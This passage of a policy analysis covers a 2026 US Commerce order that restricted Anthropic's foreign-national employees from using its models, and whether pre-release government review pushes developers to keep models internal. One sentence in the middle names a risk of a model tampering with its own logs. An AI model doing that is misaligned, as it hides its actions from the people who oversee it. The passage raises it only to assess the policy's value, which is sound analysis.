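US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that this can cover foreign employees who use a controlled model, even indirectly, through a company's internal tools. Anthropic confirmed that the order of 12 June applied to its foreign national employees.

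The order exempted permanent US residents, so a rumour that it had locked out one of Anthropic's best-known researchers was wrong. For other foreign staff, the restriction on Mythos 5 lasted two weeks. Lutnick's letter of 26 June lifted it for "Anthropic's foreign national employees", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June.

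We know that the restriction applied to internal use, but not how much work it disrupted. Anthropic's statements do not give the number of employees who lost access or describe the work they had to stop. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, relaying a New York Times report, describes staff confusion about the reasons for the order but mentions no particular project that the order interrupted.

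Anthropic legally needed a government licence before those employees could use its own models, so their internal use required government approval. This was a poor way to reduce the risks of internal use. An American employee could steal the weights as easily as a Canadian one, and a model could tamper with its logs regardless of its supervisor's nationality. Still, the government can act quickly inside a company, even if the model never has customers.

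### Whether release controls keep models in-house

A review before release lengthens internal use, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for six weeks and then gives the government the full 30 days to review it. Staff can keep using the model during the review, so internal use before release grows from 42 days to 72. On the same assumptions as for Mythos Preview, that would raise the chance of a quarterly California filing falling due before release from 46% to 79%. The federal government would at least know about the model during the last 30 days, although its tests would focus on hacking.

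A developer might also hold a model back deliberately. Review makes release slower and riskier but doesn't make the model less useful to the company's own researchers, so keeping it in-house becomes relatively more attractive. This would matter most for automated AI research, where a company can benefit from a model for months without selling it.

There is no direct evidence in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases that either company kept a model internal to avoid review. Neither company's statements describe doing so, and both pushed hard to get their products to customers. The reported debate at the two companies over keeping some frontier models in-house could have many causes, including fear of misuse and the cost of serving a large model.

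If review delays a release by two or three weeks, sales revenue probably outweighs the incentive to keep the model internal. If the delay is several months, it might not. The company could then sell a weaker version that passes review easily and keep the strongest one for its researchers.

The government could remove this advantage by starting the review when a model enters wide internal use instead of when it is ready for release. If staff could keep using the model during the review, the policy would amount to early notification with government testing. If they had to wait for the result, the policy would require approval for internal use, and the developer would lose research time as well as sales.
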